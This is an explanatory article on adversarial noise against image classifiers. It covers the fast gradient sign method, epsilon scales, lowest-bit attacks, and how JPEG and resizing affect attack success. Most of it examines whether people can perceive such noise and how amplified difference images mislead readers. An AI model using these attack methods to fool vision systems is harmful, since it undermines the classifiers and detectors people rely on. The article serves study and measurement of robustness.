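# Can people see adversarial noise? Amplified pictures, pixel changes and human viewing tests

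## What adversarial noise is and what "imperceptible" can mean

Adversarial noise is a small, deliberately computed change to a digital image that causes a computer vision system to make a mistake. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which are programs that give a picture a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". The classifier labels the original picture correctly but gives the altered one a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and usually describe the noise as imperceptible to people. Whether that description is right depends on the size of the change and on what "imperceptible" means.

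### Levels and perturbations

An ordinary image file stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, because the file uses eight bits to store it. One step on this scale is called a level. A pixel at (128, 128, 128) is mid-grey, and (129, 128, 128) is the same grey with the smallest possible increase in red. The file cannot store fractions of a level, so software that saves the picture rounds a half-level change to either zero or a whole level.

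The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, calculated for each colour value of each pixel. These differences can be positive or negative. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker can change each one separately.

### How the gradient gives the direction

A classifier's loss, J, is a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. Training software calculates how J would change with each of the model's internal parameters, then adjusts them to reduce J. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how J would change with each colour value in the image. Together, these rates of change form the gradient, written ∇J. The attacker can increase J by slightly raising the colour values with positive rates and lowering those with negative rates.

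Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a recipe of one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, so the formula moves nearly every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Software then clips any value outside the permitted range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Stronger attacks take several smaller steps and keep the total change within ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this iterative version gives better results than the single step, which was designed for speed.

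Goodfellow and colleagues propose that such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of one level, the total moves by about 1,505. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 4. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the attack to work on them too.

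An earlier experiment had already shown that the amount of noise has little to do with the damage. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still identified 51% correctly. Noise computed to fool particular classifiers, with about a sixteenth of that spread, reduced those classifiers' accuracy to 0%.

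### The ways of writing ε

ε is the noise limit, the most that any colour value may change, and authors write it on different scales. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) gives it in bare levels, as 8 or 16. Much software rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1, which turns 8 levels into 8/255, the default setting in Torchattacks, a library of attack code. As a decimal this is 0.0314, and some authors shorten it. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to withstand such noise, marks several entries as using 0.031, or about 7.9/255, in place of 8/255. For questions of visibility that difference is negligible.

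When a model takes inputs from −1 to 1, the range is two units wide, so one pixel level is 2/255 and a given ε amounts to half as many levels as it would on the 0-to-1 scale. The number of levels is ε times 255, divided by the width of the input range.

| ε as written | Range of the model's inputs | Limit in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 0.031 | 0 to 1 | 7.9 |
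| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 12.75 |

TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* uses a model of this kind. Its settings of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15 are about 1.3, 13 and 19 levels, not the 2.6, 26 and 38 that a 0-to-1 range would give. The same correction probably applies to the best-known example, a panda image that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with an ε of .007. They equate this with the smallest step of an 8-bit image, which roughly fits inputs from −1 to 1, but they do not state the range. For one set of small colour photographs, they report ε = .1 after rescaling the data to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which can't be converted to levels without the constants used in the rescaling.

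### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A pixel norm reduces a whole perturbation to one number. Suppose the four pixels of a grey picture change by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels. The ∞-norm is the largest change, ignoring its sign, so it is 8. The 2-norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16. If one pixel changes by +16 instead and the other three stay the same, both norms are 16. A cap of 8 on the ∞-norm therefore allows the even speckle but not the single bright dot, while any cap on the 2-norm allows both or neither.

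ε is normally a cap on the ∞-norm, and the fast gradient sign method uses all of it, since it moves nearly every value by the full ε. The 2-norm grows with the number of pixels, so authors often divide it by the square root of that number. The result is the root-mean-square change, which is 8 levels for both of the four-pixel examples.

Norms measure changes in pixel levels, not changes in the light that reaches the eye. Luminance is the amount of light that a patch of screen sends towards the viewer, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength, and is measured in candelas per square metre. It is not proportional to pixel level. On a standard screen, level 128 gives only about a fifth of the light of level 255. The contrast of a pattern is the difference between its lightest and darkest luminance divided by their sum, so stripes of 102 and 98 candelas per square metre have a contrast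 of 4/200, or 0.02. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer reports, or detects at a stated rate such as three times in four.

### Where the claim came from

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in a 2013 paper that also claimed people cannot see the noise. Their method searched for the perturbation with the smallest 2-norm that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They described the change as "hardly perceptible" in the abstract, "imperceptible" in the introduction and "visually hard to distinguish" in the results. These claims differ, because a person can still perceive something that is hardly perceptible. They reported no viewing test for any of these claims and printed examples for readers to judge.

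Their own measurements make the claim much more plausible for photographs than for handwritten digits, though they meant "hard to distinguish" to cover both. For photographs they report an average distortion of 0.0065, which is about 1.7 levels if it is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, as it is elsewhere in the paper. For digits, the average distortion needed to defeat the various classifiers completely was between 0.058 and 0.14, or about 15 to 36 levels, much of it on a plain background. Goodfellow and colleagues were more careful a year later, when they wrote that the differences were "indistinguishable to the human eye" on some datasets and named ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

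Later statements often drop the restriction. TensorFlow's tutorial describes adversarial examples in general as indistinguishable to the human eye, but also warns that its own perturbations become easier to identify as ε increases. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the original and altered pictures as seeming identical to the human eye. Yet the noise has grown since the original claim. At a limit of 8 levels, the fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by 8, almost five times the average distortion of the 2013 photographs. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a critique of the field's assumptions about attackers, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) remarked that perturbations in more recent work were usually large enough to perceive. So even if the original claim was true of the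 original photographs, it is not evidence that people can't see noise of 8 or 16 levels.

### Four claims under one word

Researchers do not agree that adversarial noise has to be imperceptible at all. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues against the requirement, and quotes Elsayed and colleagues, who call it a common misunderstanding that imperceptibility belongs to the definition. Those who do require it may mean quite different things. *The Attack Generator* (2019) describes imperceptibility as "a very abstract concept" and notes that an attacker usually has some more specific kind in mind. At least four claims are in circulation:

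- *Indistinguishable*: nobody can tell the altered image from the original beside it.
- *Unnoticed*: nobody who sees the altered image alone can tell that it is altered.
- *Unsuspicious*: people notice something, but think nothing of it.
- *Recognisable*: people still name the object correctly.

Indistinguishability is the most demanding meaning of "imperceptible". Gilmer and colleagues chose the term because it stresses the comparison with the starting image, and they point out that whether observers can tell the two apart depends on how long they may look and how motivated they are to find a difference. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a test of indistinguishability in which 26 volunteers saw original and altered face photographs side by side and had to say which one was altered, or that both were the same.

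An observer who sees one image alone can compare it only with an idea of what such images normally look like. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for viewing tests, uses this kind of comparison to define imperceptibility. People rate how much each image looks modified, and an attack counts as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by no more than a set tolerance. Altered images are therefore judged against the collection that the originals came from. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and artefacts of their own, so an altered image that looks like another poor photograph can pass even if the change would be visible beside the original.

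Some tests fall between the two claims. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged images one at a time. But each set of 50 contained ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four with increasing noise, so participants could compare an image with their memory of another version.

Whether a change looks suspicious depends on the setting as well as the image. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, observe that attacks on physical objects typically aim to be unsuspicious even when people can perceive the change, and that "unsuspicious" has no universal definition. Gilmer and colleagues describe a banned person who walks past security guards in a disguise. The guards can study the face for as long as they like, and the disguise works if they believe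 the face is real.

An image is recognisable if people can still tell what it shows. In another example from Gilmer and colleagues, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping because they can still follow the fight. Recognisability is the easiest claim to support and the easiest to mistake for a stronger one. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) reports that more than 95% of 20 volunteers could identify the true class of altered images, and concludes that the images are "not easily noticed by humans". The result doesn't support that conclusion, because people can recognise a panda under a lot of visible noise.

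If an image is indistinguishable from its original under given viewing conditions, the other three claims should also hold under those conditions, provided they hold for the original. None of those three claims implies that the images are indistinguishable. Which claim matters depends on the purpose. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case, although subtle changes may well give an attacker time or deniability. The scientific puzzle of 2013 requires indistinguishability, or something close to it, because the surprise was that a model changed its answer where a person saw no change.

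An altered handwritten 7 shows how the claims differ. Goodfellow and colleagues altered such digits with ε = .25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 64 levels. When the digit is shown in white on black, its background starts at level 0 and turns dark grey wherever the gradient's sign is positive. The blotches are obvious beside the clean original. The strokes are still far brighter than their surroundings, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues say that people read such images without difficulty. They report no test of this, but it is plausible. The error rate of the simple classifier they attacked, which told 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99%. Whether the altered 7 would arouse suspicion depends on the viewer, and a clerk who handles bad photocopies all day might not find it unusual.

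## Making a difference image that can be seen

A difference image shows only the perturbation. At its true strength it would be nearly black. A colour value that the attack raised by 8 levels would appear at level 8 out of 255, and one that it lowered by 8 would not appear at all, because an image file has no negative levels. People who publish these pictures therefore multiply the changes by a gain, and many also shift them so that mid-grey means no change. The result depends on which files they subtracted and how they converted the differences to levels.

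### Subtracting the saved files

Attack software calculates in decimals. Suppose it raises one colour value from 100 to 101.3 and another from 100 to 100.3. A file that stores the nearest whole level holds 101 and 100, so the first change shrinks to one level and the second disappears. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes this gap between the picture that an attack computes and the picture that a program saves and loads again. A difference image made from the decimals would show noise that isn't in the file.

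Programs also differ in how they turn a decimal into a whole level. *DMS* (2024) lists three usual methods: rounding up, cutting off the decimals, and rounding to the nearest whole number. Some attacks choose the direction separately for each value, and *DMS* uses the gradient to pick the direction that helps the attack. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) uses separate symbols for the decimal perturbation the attack produced and the whole-number perturbation the file stores, and it looks for a good whole-number version instead of simply rounding. If each of n values may go either up or down, there are 2ⁿ possible files. The decimals alone therefore don't determine the stored noise, but subtracting the original file from the altered one gives it directly.

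Rounding hardly changes strong noise, but it can change weak noise noticeably. Rounding errors spread evenly between −½ and +½ have a root-mean-square size of about 0.29 levels. Added to noise of 8 levels, they give √(64 + 0.083), or 8.005, but they would raise noise of half a level to about 0.58. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding had almost no effect on attacks with large distortion. Iterative attacks, however, often stop just across the border between two classes, and rounding sometimes pushed their images back to the correct side. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that an attacker who has to save the picture in a common format such as PNG or JPEG can't avoid this problem. It is therefore worth running the saved file through the model again before calling it an adversarial example.

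Many programs load images as unsigned 8-bit integers, which cannot be negative, so subtracting one image from another can give wrong values. In that format, 92 − 100 wraps round to 248 instead of −8, which turns a slight darkening into a large brightening. Converting both files to signed integers before subtracting prevents this. The difference, d, is the stored perturbation in whole levels.

Differences near black and white are often smaller than ε because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. An attack with a limit of 8 can move a value of 100 to 108 or 92, but it can raise 254 by only 1 and lower 3 by only 3. Someone who draws the noise as ε times the sign of the gradient, instead of computing it from the image files, will show changes that the picture doesn't contain.

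Before choosing a gain, it helps to calculate the largest change, the root-mean-square change and the share of colour values that changed. Fast gradient noise with a limit of 8 should change nearly every value, and the largest change should be 8. If the largest change is 40, something other than the noise differs between the files. If every difference is zero, no gain will make anything visible.

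### What compression and resizing leave

PNG compression is lossless, so a PNG file preserves pixel levels exactly. JPEG compression loses information because it represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of patterns, from smooth to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the fine ones. This rounding can erase faint noise and also introduces its own changes, some larger than ε.

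A difference image for a JPEG file can sensibly be made in two ways. Subtracting the uncompressed original from the altered JPEG shows everything that has changed, including compression errors unrelated to the attack. Subtracting a JPEG of the original, saved with the same settings, comes closer to showing what is left of the noise. It doesn't isolate the noise perfectly, because a small change can alter how JPEG rounds the strength of a pattern, which changes pixels across the block.

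Compression can undo an attack as well as blur its traces. In an example from *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), noise of one level changed a classifier's answer for a photograph of a lizard from "agama" (0.99 probability) to "rock crab" (0.93), and JPEG compression of the altered picture restored "agama" at 0.96. Compression can also weaken attacks that use stronger noise. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that find the right place to click in a screenshot. With noise limited to 16 levels, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate of one attack, which was not designed to survive compression, from 75% to 20% on one model.

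Pictures on the internet often go through such steps without the attacker's involvement. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images are compressed and resized on upload, and that light JPEG compression (quality 90) slightly weakened noise with limits of 2 to 8 levels. If the claim is about pictures seen on a website, the subtraction should use the file that the website delivers.

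Resizing can remove noise completely. Suppose the changes form a checkerboard of +8 and −8, and a program halves the picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. Every block contains two increases and two decreases, so the average change is zero. Enlarging a picture by copying pixels preserves the levels, but smooth enlargement adds levels in between.

The two files must also line up. Classifiers usually shrink and crop a photograph before using it, so the subtraction should use the shrunken and cropped original. If one picture is shifted by one pixel, an edge between levels 50 and 200 produces a difference of 150, and the outlines of the photograph appear in the difference image. *MissClick* avoids this by subtracting the processed clean screenshot from the final saved one without resizing either.

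### Signed gain around mid-grey

The most generally useful display rule keeps the direction of each change:

V = clip(128 + k·d, 0, 255)

Here V is the level shown and k is the gain. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. An unchanged value appears as 128, an increase appears lighter, and a decrease appears darker.

With k = 10, changes of +1 and −1 appear as 138 and 118, and changes of +8 and −8 appear as 208 and 48. Changes of +16 and −16 would need levels 288 and −32, so the picture shows them as 255 and 0. It clips all changes beyond about 12 levels in this way, so a change of +13 looks the same as a change of +16.

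To avoid clipping, 128 + kε must not exceed 255, so the largest safe gain k is about 127/ε. In whole numbers, that is 31 for a limit ε of 4 levels, 15 for 8 and 7 for 16. A figure that compares several strengths needs the same gain for all of them, chosen for the strongest. With k = 7, changes of 4, 8 and 16 levels appear 28, 56 and 112 levels from mid-grey, which keeps them in proportion.

*MissClick* uses the same formula with a gain of 10, stated as clip(0.5 + 10δ, 0, 1), where δ is the change on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies this to noise with limits of 4, 8 and 16 levels, but the gain is too high for 16. Changes of 8 levels appear 80 levels from mid-grey, while changes of 16 stop at about 128 instead of reaching 160, so they look 1.6 times as strong as changes of 8 instead of twice as strong. The caption is still a good model, because a reader can work this out from the formula.

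The rule applies to red, green and blue separately, which explains the coloured speckle in many published figures. A pixel changed by (+8, −8, −8) appears as (208, 48, 48), a strong red, although in the photograph it is only slightly redder than before.

### Absolute difference

Another common rule discards the direction of the change:

V = min(255, k·|d|)

Black now means no change, and brighter pixels mean a larger change in either direction. With k = 10, changes of 1, 8 and 16 levels appear as 10, 80 and 160, and changes above 25 levels are clipped. The largest gain that avoids clipping is 255/ε, about twice the limit for the signed rule.

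Absolute differences are good for showing where an attack changed the picture, especially if it altered only some of the pixels. They are a poor choice for fast gradient noise. Nearly every value has moved by +8 or −8 and so appears as 80, which makes the result an even dark grey with no pattern.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) shows the same noise in two ways: as absolute values multiplied by 50, and as signed values multiplied by 20 and centered on 128, which it calls a standard approach. The multipliers are high because the noise is faint. Its 2-norm is 1, which would be a root-mean-square change of about 0.66 levels on the 0 to 255 scale if the images have 224 by 224 pixels and the inputs run from 0 to 1.

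A caption that gives only the gain leaves the reader to guess whether the picture shows signed or absolute differences. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) labels its noise pictures "×15 magnified", and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) has "amplified ×10 for visibility". At a gain of 15, a nearly black patch means a decrease of about 8 levels under the signed rule and no change under the absolute one. Readers can often tell which rule was used from the unchanged areas, which are grey under the signed rule and black under the absolute one, but noise that covers the whole image may leave no unchanged areas.

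Some papers show absolute differences as a heat map, in which either lighter or darker colours can mean larger differences. In a figure from *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper about removing adversarial noise, lighter colours mean smaller differences, the opposite of an ordinary absolute difference image.

### Sign maps and stretching

A sign map shows only the direction of each change, so changes of 1, 8 and 16 levels in the same direction look the same. Increases appear as 255, decreases as 0 and unchanged values as mid-grey.

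A sign map suits fast gradient noise, where the changes are nearly all the same size and differ mainly in direction. It suits iterative noise less well, because those changes can differ in size from pixel to pixel, and a sign map shows a change of one level as prominently as a change of 16. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) observes that iterative methods do not always reach the ε limit, so a caption should report the largest change measured in the files as well as ε.

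Stretching chooses the gain automatically. The program finds the smallest and largest differences in the image and spreads everything between them over the full range:

V = 255 · (d − min) / (max − min)

Stretching maps the lowest value in a difference image to 0 and the highest to 255. Noise that runs from −1 to +1 is therefore amplified 127.5 times and noise that runs from −16 to +16 about 8 times, so the two pictures look equally strong. Stretching is useful for examining the structure of a single perturbation but useless for comparing strengths. It can also happen by accident, because Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, stretches single-channel pictures by default.

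In stretched pictures, the grey level that represents "no change" varies from picture to picture. If the differences run from −2 to +8, an unchanged value appears as 51, a dark grey. A single extreme value can also compress the rest into a narrow range of greys. If most changes are −1 or +1 but one colour value has risen by 16, the ordinary changes appear as 0 and 30, and the picture is almost black.

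| Rule | ±1 level | ±8 levels | ±16 levels | What the caption must state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gain, k = 10 | 138 / 118 | 208 / 48 | 255 / 0, clipped | Gain, level for no change, share of values clipped |
| Absolute difference, k = 10 | 10 | 80 | 160 | Gain, loss of direction, direction of any colour scale |
| Sign map | 255 / 0 | 255 / 0 | 255 / 0 | That size is not shown, and the real size in levels |
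| Stretching | 255 / 0 | 255 / 0 | 255 / 0 | Smallest and largest difference in levels |

Whatever the scaling rule, the author should also state in the caption which files were subtracted and whether they were resized. For noise with a limit of 8, a complete caption could read: "Altered PNG minus original PNG, 224 × 224 pixels, not resized. Each colour value shows 128 + 15d, where d is the change, so mid-grey means no change. The largest change is 8 levels, and no values were clipped." The difference image should be a PNG too, since JPEG compression would add marks to the pattern.

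### The two recipes of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues used both main rules in their 2013 paper. For photographs altered to fool AlexNet, an image classifier, they used the signed rule with k = 10: they magnified the difference ten times, shifted it by 128 and clamped the result. For a second network, which they had trained to recognise cars, they printed the "magnified absolute value" of the difference but did not state the gain. A reader can therefore recover the approximate pixel changes from the AlexNet pictures but not from the car pictures.

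The AlexNet caption gives an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 levels. At this gain, a typical change appears about 17 levels from mid-grey, at 111 or 145. Clipping begins at more than seven times the average change, so it probably affected few values. However, the method doesn't cap individual changes, and the caption doesn't give the number of clipped values.

The figure of 1.7 levels is uncertain. Szegedy and colleagues give their distortion formula for handwritten digits, which have one grey value per pixel, and divide by the number of pixels. If they also divided by the number of pixels for colour photographs, which have three values per pixel, the root-mean-square change per colour value is √3 times smaller, at about one level.

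### The panda

The best-known picture of adversarial noise uses neither of these methods. Goodfellow and colleagues printed three panels as a sum, in which a panda plus .007 times a square of coloured speckle equals an apparently identical panda. The classifier classified the first picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the last as "gibbon" with 99.3%. The middle panel is labelled "nematode" at 8.2%, apparently the classifier's output for the speckle alone.

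The middle panel is a sign map at full strength. Every colour value is +1 or −1, except where the gradient is exactly zero. The noise added to the panda was .007 times as strong, so the panel exaggerates it by a factor of about 143. If the model's inputs run from −1 to 1, the panel's values appear as 0 and 255, which makes each pixel black, white or one of six pure colours, and the added noise moves each value by less than one level. At a gain of 10, noise of one level would appear as 118 and 138, a faint texture on grey.

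The original figure includes the factor, so a careful reader can see that the panel isn't at true strength, but this warning is easily lost. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's later article on common misconceptions, shows the panda again and labels the middle panel "Tiny adversarial perturbation", which describes the actual noise rather than the amplified version in the panel.

### Whether a file can hold the panda's noise

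The original caption gives the size of the noise as about one level, the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store. Later descriptions give a smaller size. Goodfellow writes that the modification, made on 32-bit decimal values, "does not change the 8-bit representation of the image used for publication". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), a study of whether such noise sways people's judgement, states that the panda's perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so an 8-bit PNG cannot store it.

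If the inputs run from −1 to 1, one level is 2/255, or 0.00784, and .007 is 0.89 of a level. So Elsayed and colleagues are right that the noise is smaller than 1/255 of the range. It doesn't follow that a file can't store it. The outcome depends on the rounding rule, as a starting value of 100 shows:

| Rounding rule | 100 + 0.89 | 100 − 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest level | 101 | 99 |
| Cut off the decimals | 100 | 99 |
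| Up to the next level | 101 | 100 |

Rounding to the nearest level keeps the whole pattern and strengthens it slightly. The other two rules erase the changes in one direction and enlarge those in the other to a full level. None of the three rules restores the original picture, which would require a rule that always rounds towards the original value.

The table assumes that the original values are whole levels. If the program had resized the panda image before the attack and kept the decimals, the values could lie anywhere between two levels. A shift of 0.89 would then change the stored level of about 89% of them under any of the three rules.

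The later statements could still be true if the classifier's input range was wider. Rounding to the nearest level erases a change of .007 if that is less than half a level, which requires a range more than about 3.6 units wide. Some classifiers use such ranges, but one level would then be at least 0.014, and the original caption would be wrong to equate .007 with the smallest bit. The later statements are hard to reconcile with the caption, which fits a common input range. The ".007" may even be 0.00784 cut off after the third decimal, in which case the noise was exactly one level.

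The question matters because a change that leaves the file untouched is invisible for a trivial reason. A difference image would be blank at any gain, and a classifier that loaded the file would give its original answer. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this case for theoretical reasons. They argued that a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, and noted that 8-bit images "discard all information below 1/255 of the dynamic range". That is a reasonable way to think about the precision of an image, but software that rounds 100.89 stores it as 101 rather than discarding the fraction.

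### Noise in the lowest bit

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner showed that noise of about this strength can survive saving. They report that they could make Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, give a wrong answer by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The lowest bit is the last digit of a level written in binary. Flipping it raises even levels by one and lowers odd levels by one, so 128 becomes 129 and 129 becomes 128. This is slightly stricter than a limit of one level, which would also allow 129 to become 130.

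Carlini and Wagner's attack first searches among decimal values and then rounds each result to the nearest level. If rounding makes the attack fail, a second search changes one stored value at a time until the classifier is wrong again, and they say that this never failed. They counted a success only if the rounded image still fooled the classifier. They say that earlier authors largely ignored rounding. This mattered little because those authors used noise of 10% of the range (about 26 levels), which rounding rarely affects.

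How often a change of one level is enough depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the largest change in each image averaged 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.0 level) when any wrong label would do, 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for a wrong label chosen at random, and 0.01 (about 2.6 levels) for the label hardest to reach. Carlini and Wagner call the lowest-bit attack "one extreme example" in their introduction, but later write that flipping the lowest bits can produce "any desired label". Their averages fit the first description better, since many photographs must have needed more than one level to reach a chosen label.

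The stored noise of a lowest-bit attack can be extracted simply by subtracting the two files. At a gain of 10, the difference image contains only the levels 118, 128 and 138. At a gain of 127, the largest that avoids clipping, the same noise ranges from 1 to 255 and looks as harsh as the speckle beside the panda.

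## What an amplified picture shows and what it hides

In an altered photograph, viewers see the noise at its true strength, on top of a picture. An amplified difference image removes the photograph, whose detail makes a faint pattern harder to see (masking), and raises the contrast of the noise. If the author has also stretched the difference image's contrast, noise of one level can look as strong as noise of sixteen levels.

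### From levels to contrast

Contrast is a ratio of luminances, so the calculation starts by converting levels into light. Most ordinary image files use sRGB, a standard that sets how much light each level should produce. The formula appears in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, a page from the organisation that sets standards for the web. For levels above 10, the luminance of a grey of level v, as a fraction of the luminance of white, is:

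L(v) = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

If fine stripes alternate between d levels above mid-grey and d levels below it, their contrast is:

C = (L(128 + d) − L(128 − d)) / (L(128 + d) + L(128 − d))

For d = 8, the stripes have levels 136 and 120, which produce 0.2462 and 0.1878 times as much light as white. The contrast is the difference divided by the sum, 0.0584/0.4340, or 13.5%.

| Noise | Levels on the screen | Contrast |
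|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 127 and 129 | 1.7% |
| ±4 | 124 and 132 | 6.8% |
| ±8 | 120 and 136 | 13.5% |
| ±16 | 112 and 144 | 26.5% |
| ±1, gain 10 | 118 and 138 | 16.8% |
| ±8, gain 10 | 48 and 208 | 91.0% |

A gain of 10 raises the contrast of one-level noise almost exactly tenfold, so the amplified noise has more contrast than unamplified 8-level noise. The same gain raises the contrast of 8-level noise a little less than sevenfold, because contrast cannot exceed 100%.

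These figures assume an even mid-grey background, a screen that follows the standard, a dark room, and red, green and blue values that rise and fall together. On other greys, the contrast per level is roughly 2.4/(v + 14), where v is the background level. This gives 1.7% at mid-grey, 3.8% on dark grey (level 50) and 1.1% on light grey (level 200). A ±8-level change has a contrast of about 29% on the dark grey and 9% on the light grey.

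Room light reduces the difference in stripe contrast between mid-grey and darker backgrounds. If white on the screen is 100 candelas per square metre and reflections add 5 everywhere, the contrast of the 8-level stripes falls from 13.5% to 10.9% on mid-grey and from 29% to 12% on dark grey (level 50).

Adversarial noise also rarely changes red, green and blue together. In the sRGB formula, green contributes about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. On mid-grey, stripes that change only green by ±8 levels have a luminance contrast of 9.6%, compared with 1% for blue. If red rises while green and blue fall, the changes partly cancel and the contrast is 7.7%. A viewer may still notice the stripes' difference in colour even if the luminance hardly changes.

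### Two opposite misreadings

In the panda figure, the noise added to the photograph was about one level, which is a contrast of 1.7% on mid-grey. If the middle panel shows the signs of that noise as levels 0 and 255, each colour there has a contrast of 100%. A reader who sees this harsh speckle beside the photograph may wrongly conclude that the photograph must look speckled too.

Stretching makes this mistake more likely. *Smooth adversarial examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2020) prints altered photographs above pictures of the noise, with each colour channel of each noise picture stretched separately. Readers therefore can't use these pictures to compare the strength of two perturbations or the balance of red and blue within one, although the captions give the 2-norm. Some of the pictures also contain a faint copy of the original photograph, which Zhang and colleagues call a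 "phantom". It appears because the attack keeps the noise smooth where the photograph is smooth and lets it vary sharply at edges. Those same edges help to hide the noise when it is added to the photograph.

An unamplified difference image can look black even when the change in the photograph is visible, so noise that an author had to amplify is not necessarily invisible. The need to amplify comes partly from how displays convert pixel levels into light. An absolute difference of 8 levels appears as level 8 on black, which gives about 0.24% of the light of white. Raising a mid-grey pixel by the same 8 levels adds about 3% of the light of white, roughly twelve times as much.

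Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, altered chest X-rays with a fast gradient attack at ε = 0.021, which cut a diagnostic network's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They print the noise amplified tenfold and state that it is invisible at its true strength. They base this on a visual inspection but don't say who looked or under what conditions, and they report no test with observers.

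The size of the noise is uncertain too. Gabriel and Yusuf equate ε with 2.1% of the intensity range, or about 5.4 levels, which would give a contrast of about 9% on mid-grey. But they also normalised the images, dividing the colour values by standard deviations of about 0.225. If they applied the attack to the normalised values, the change was only about 1.2 levels and the contrast about 2%. The claim that the noise is invisible is much more plausible for the smaller change.

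A series of altered photographs avoids both mistakes better than a difference image does. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) adds the same perturbation to a photograph at a range of strengths and gives the size of the noise for each. From a certain strength, the noise is clearly perceptible and covers parts of the object. The authors use the series to estimate roughly when the noise becomes visible. Their estimate depends on what they could see themselves, but readers can look at the noise on the photograph itself.

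### Magnifying the altered photograph

Zhang and colleagues remark that anyone who has both images and isolates the perturbation can always see it. They ask a harder question: can a person who has only the altered image magnify the noise enough to tell that something is wrong? Their procedure, "adversarial magnification", needs no original. It replaces each colour value x with:

mag(x) = (x − μ) / (β·s + (1 − β)·S)

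Here μ is the local average around the pixel, s is the local standard deviation and S is the standard deviation of the whole image. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.8. They calculate μ with a bilateral filter, a blur that preserves edges by giving more weight to nearby pixels of similar colour. Subtracting μ leaves the fine variation, and dividing by the mixture of s and S boosts that variation most where the picture is smooth.

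In a photograph of sky and grass with a global standard deviation of 50 levels, the sky might vary locally by about 1 level and the grass by about 30. The divisor is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 for the sky and 34 for the grass, so the typical magnified variation is 0.09 in the sky and 0.88 in the grass. Adding random noise of ±8 levels raises the magnified variation in the sky to about 0.49, more than five times as much, so the noise stands out there. In the grass it rises by only about 1%, so the noise remains hard to see.

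Zhang and colleagues show one photograph with and without the noise of several attacks. After magnification, the noise of the popular attacks is easy to see. They even recognise the pattern of a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many different images. The noise from their own smooth attack remains hidden, and they conclude that a person cannot tell this altered image from the original even with magnification. They did not test this with observers, so the conclusion is their own reading of the figure.

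If the procedure amplifies a change and nobody can see it afterwards, it is reasonable to infer that nobody could see it before. But the procedure removes some changes altogether. If an attack brightens every colour value by 16 levels without reaching white, each local average also rises by 16 and the amplified picture stays the same. Someone comparing the original and altered images side by side could well see the difference. A gradual change in brightness across the sky would also largely disappear from the amplified picture.

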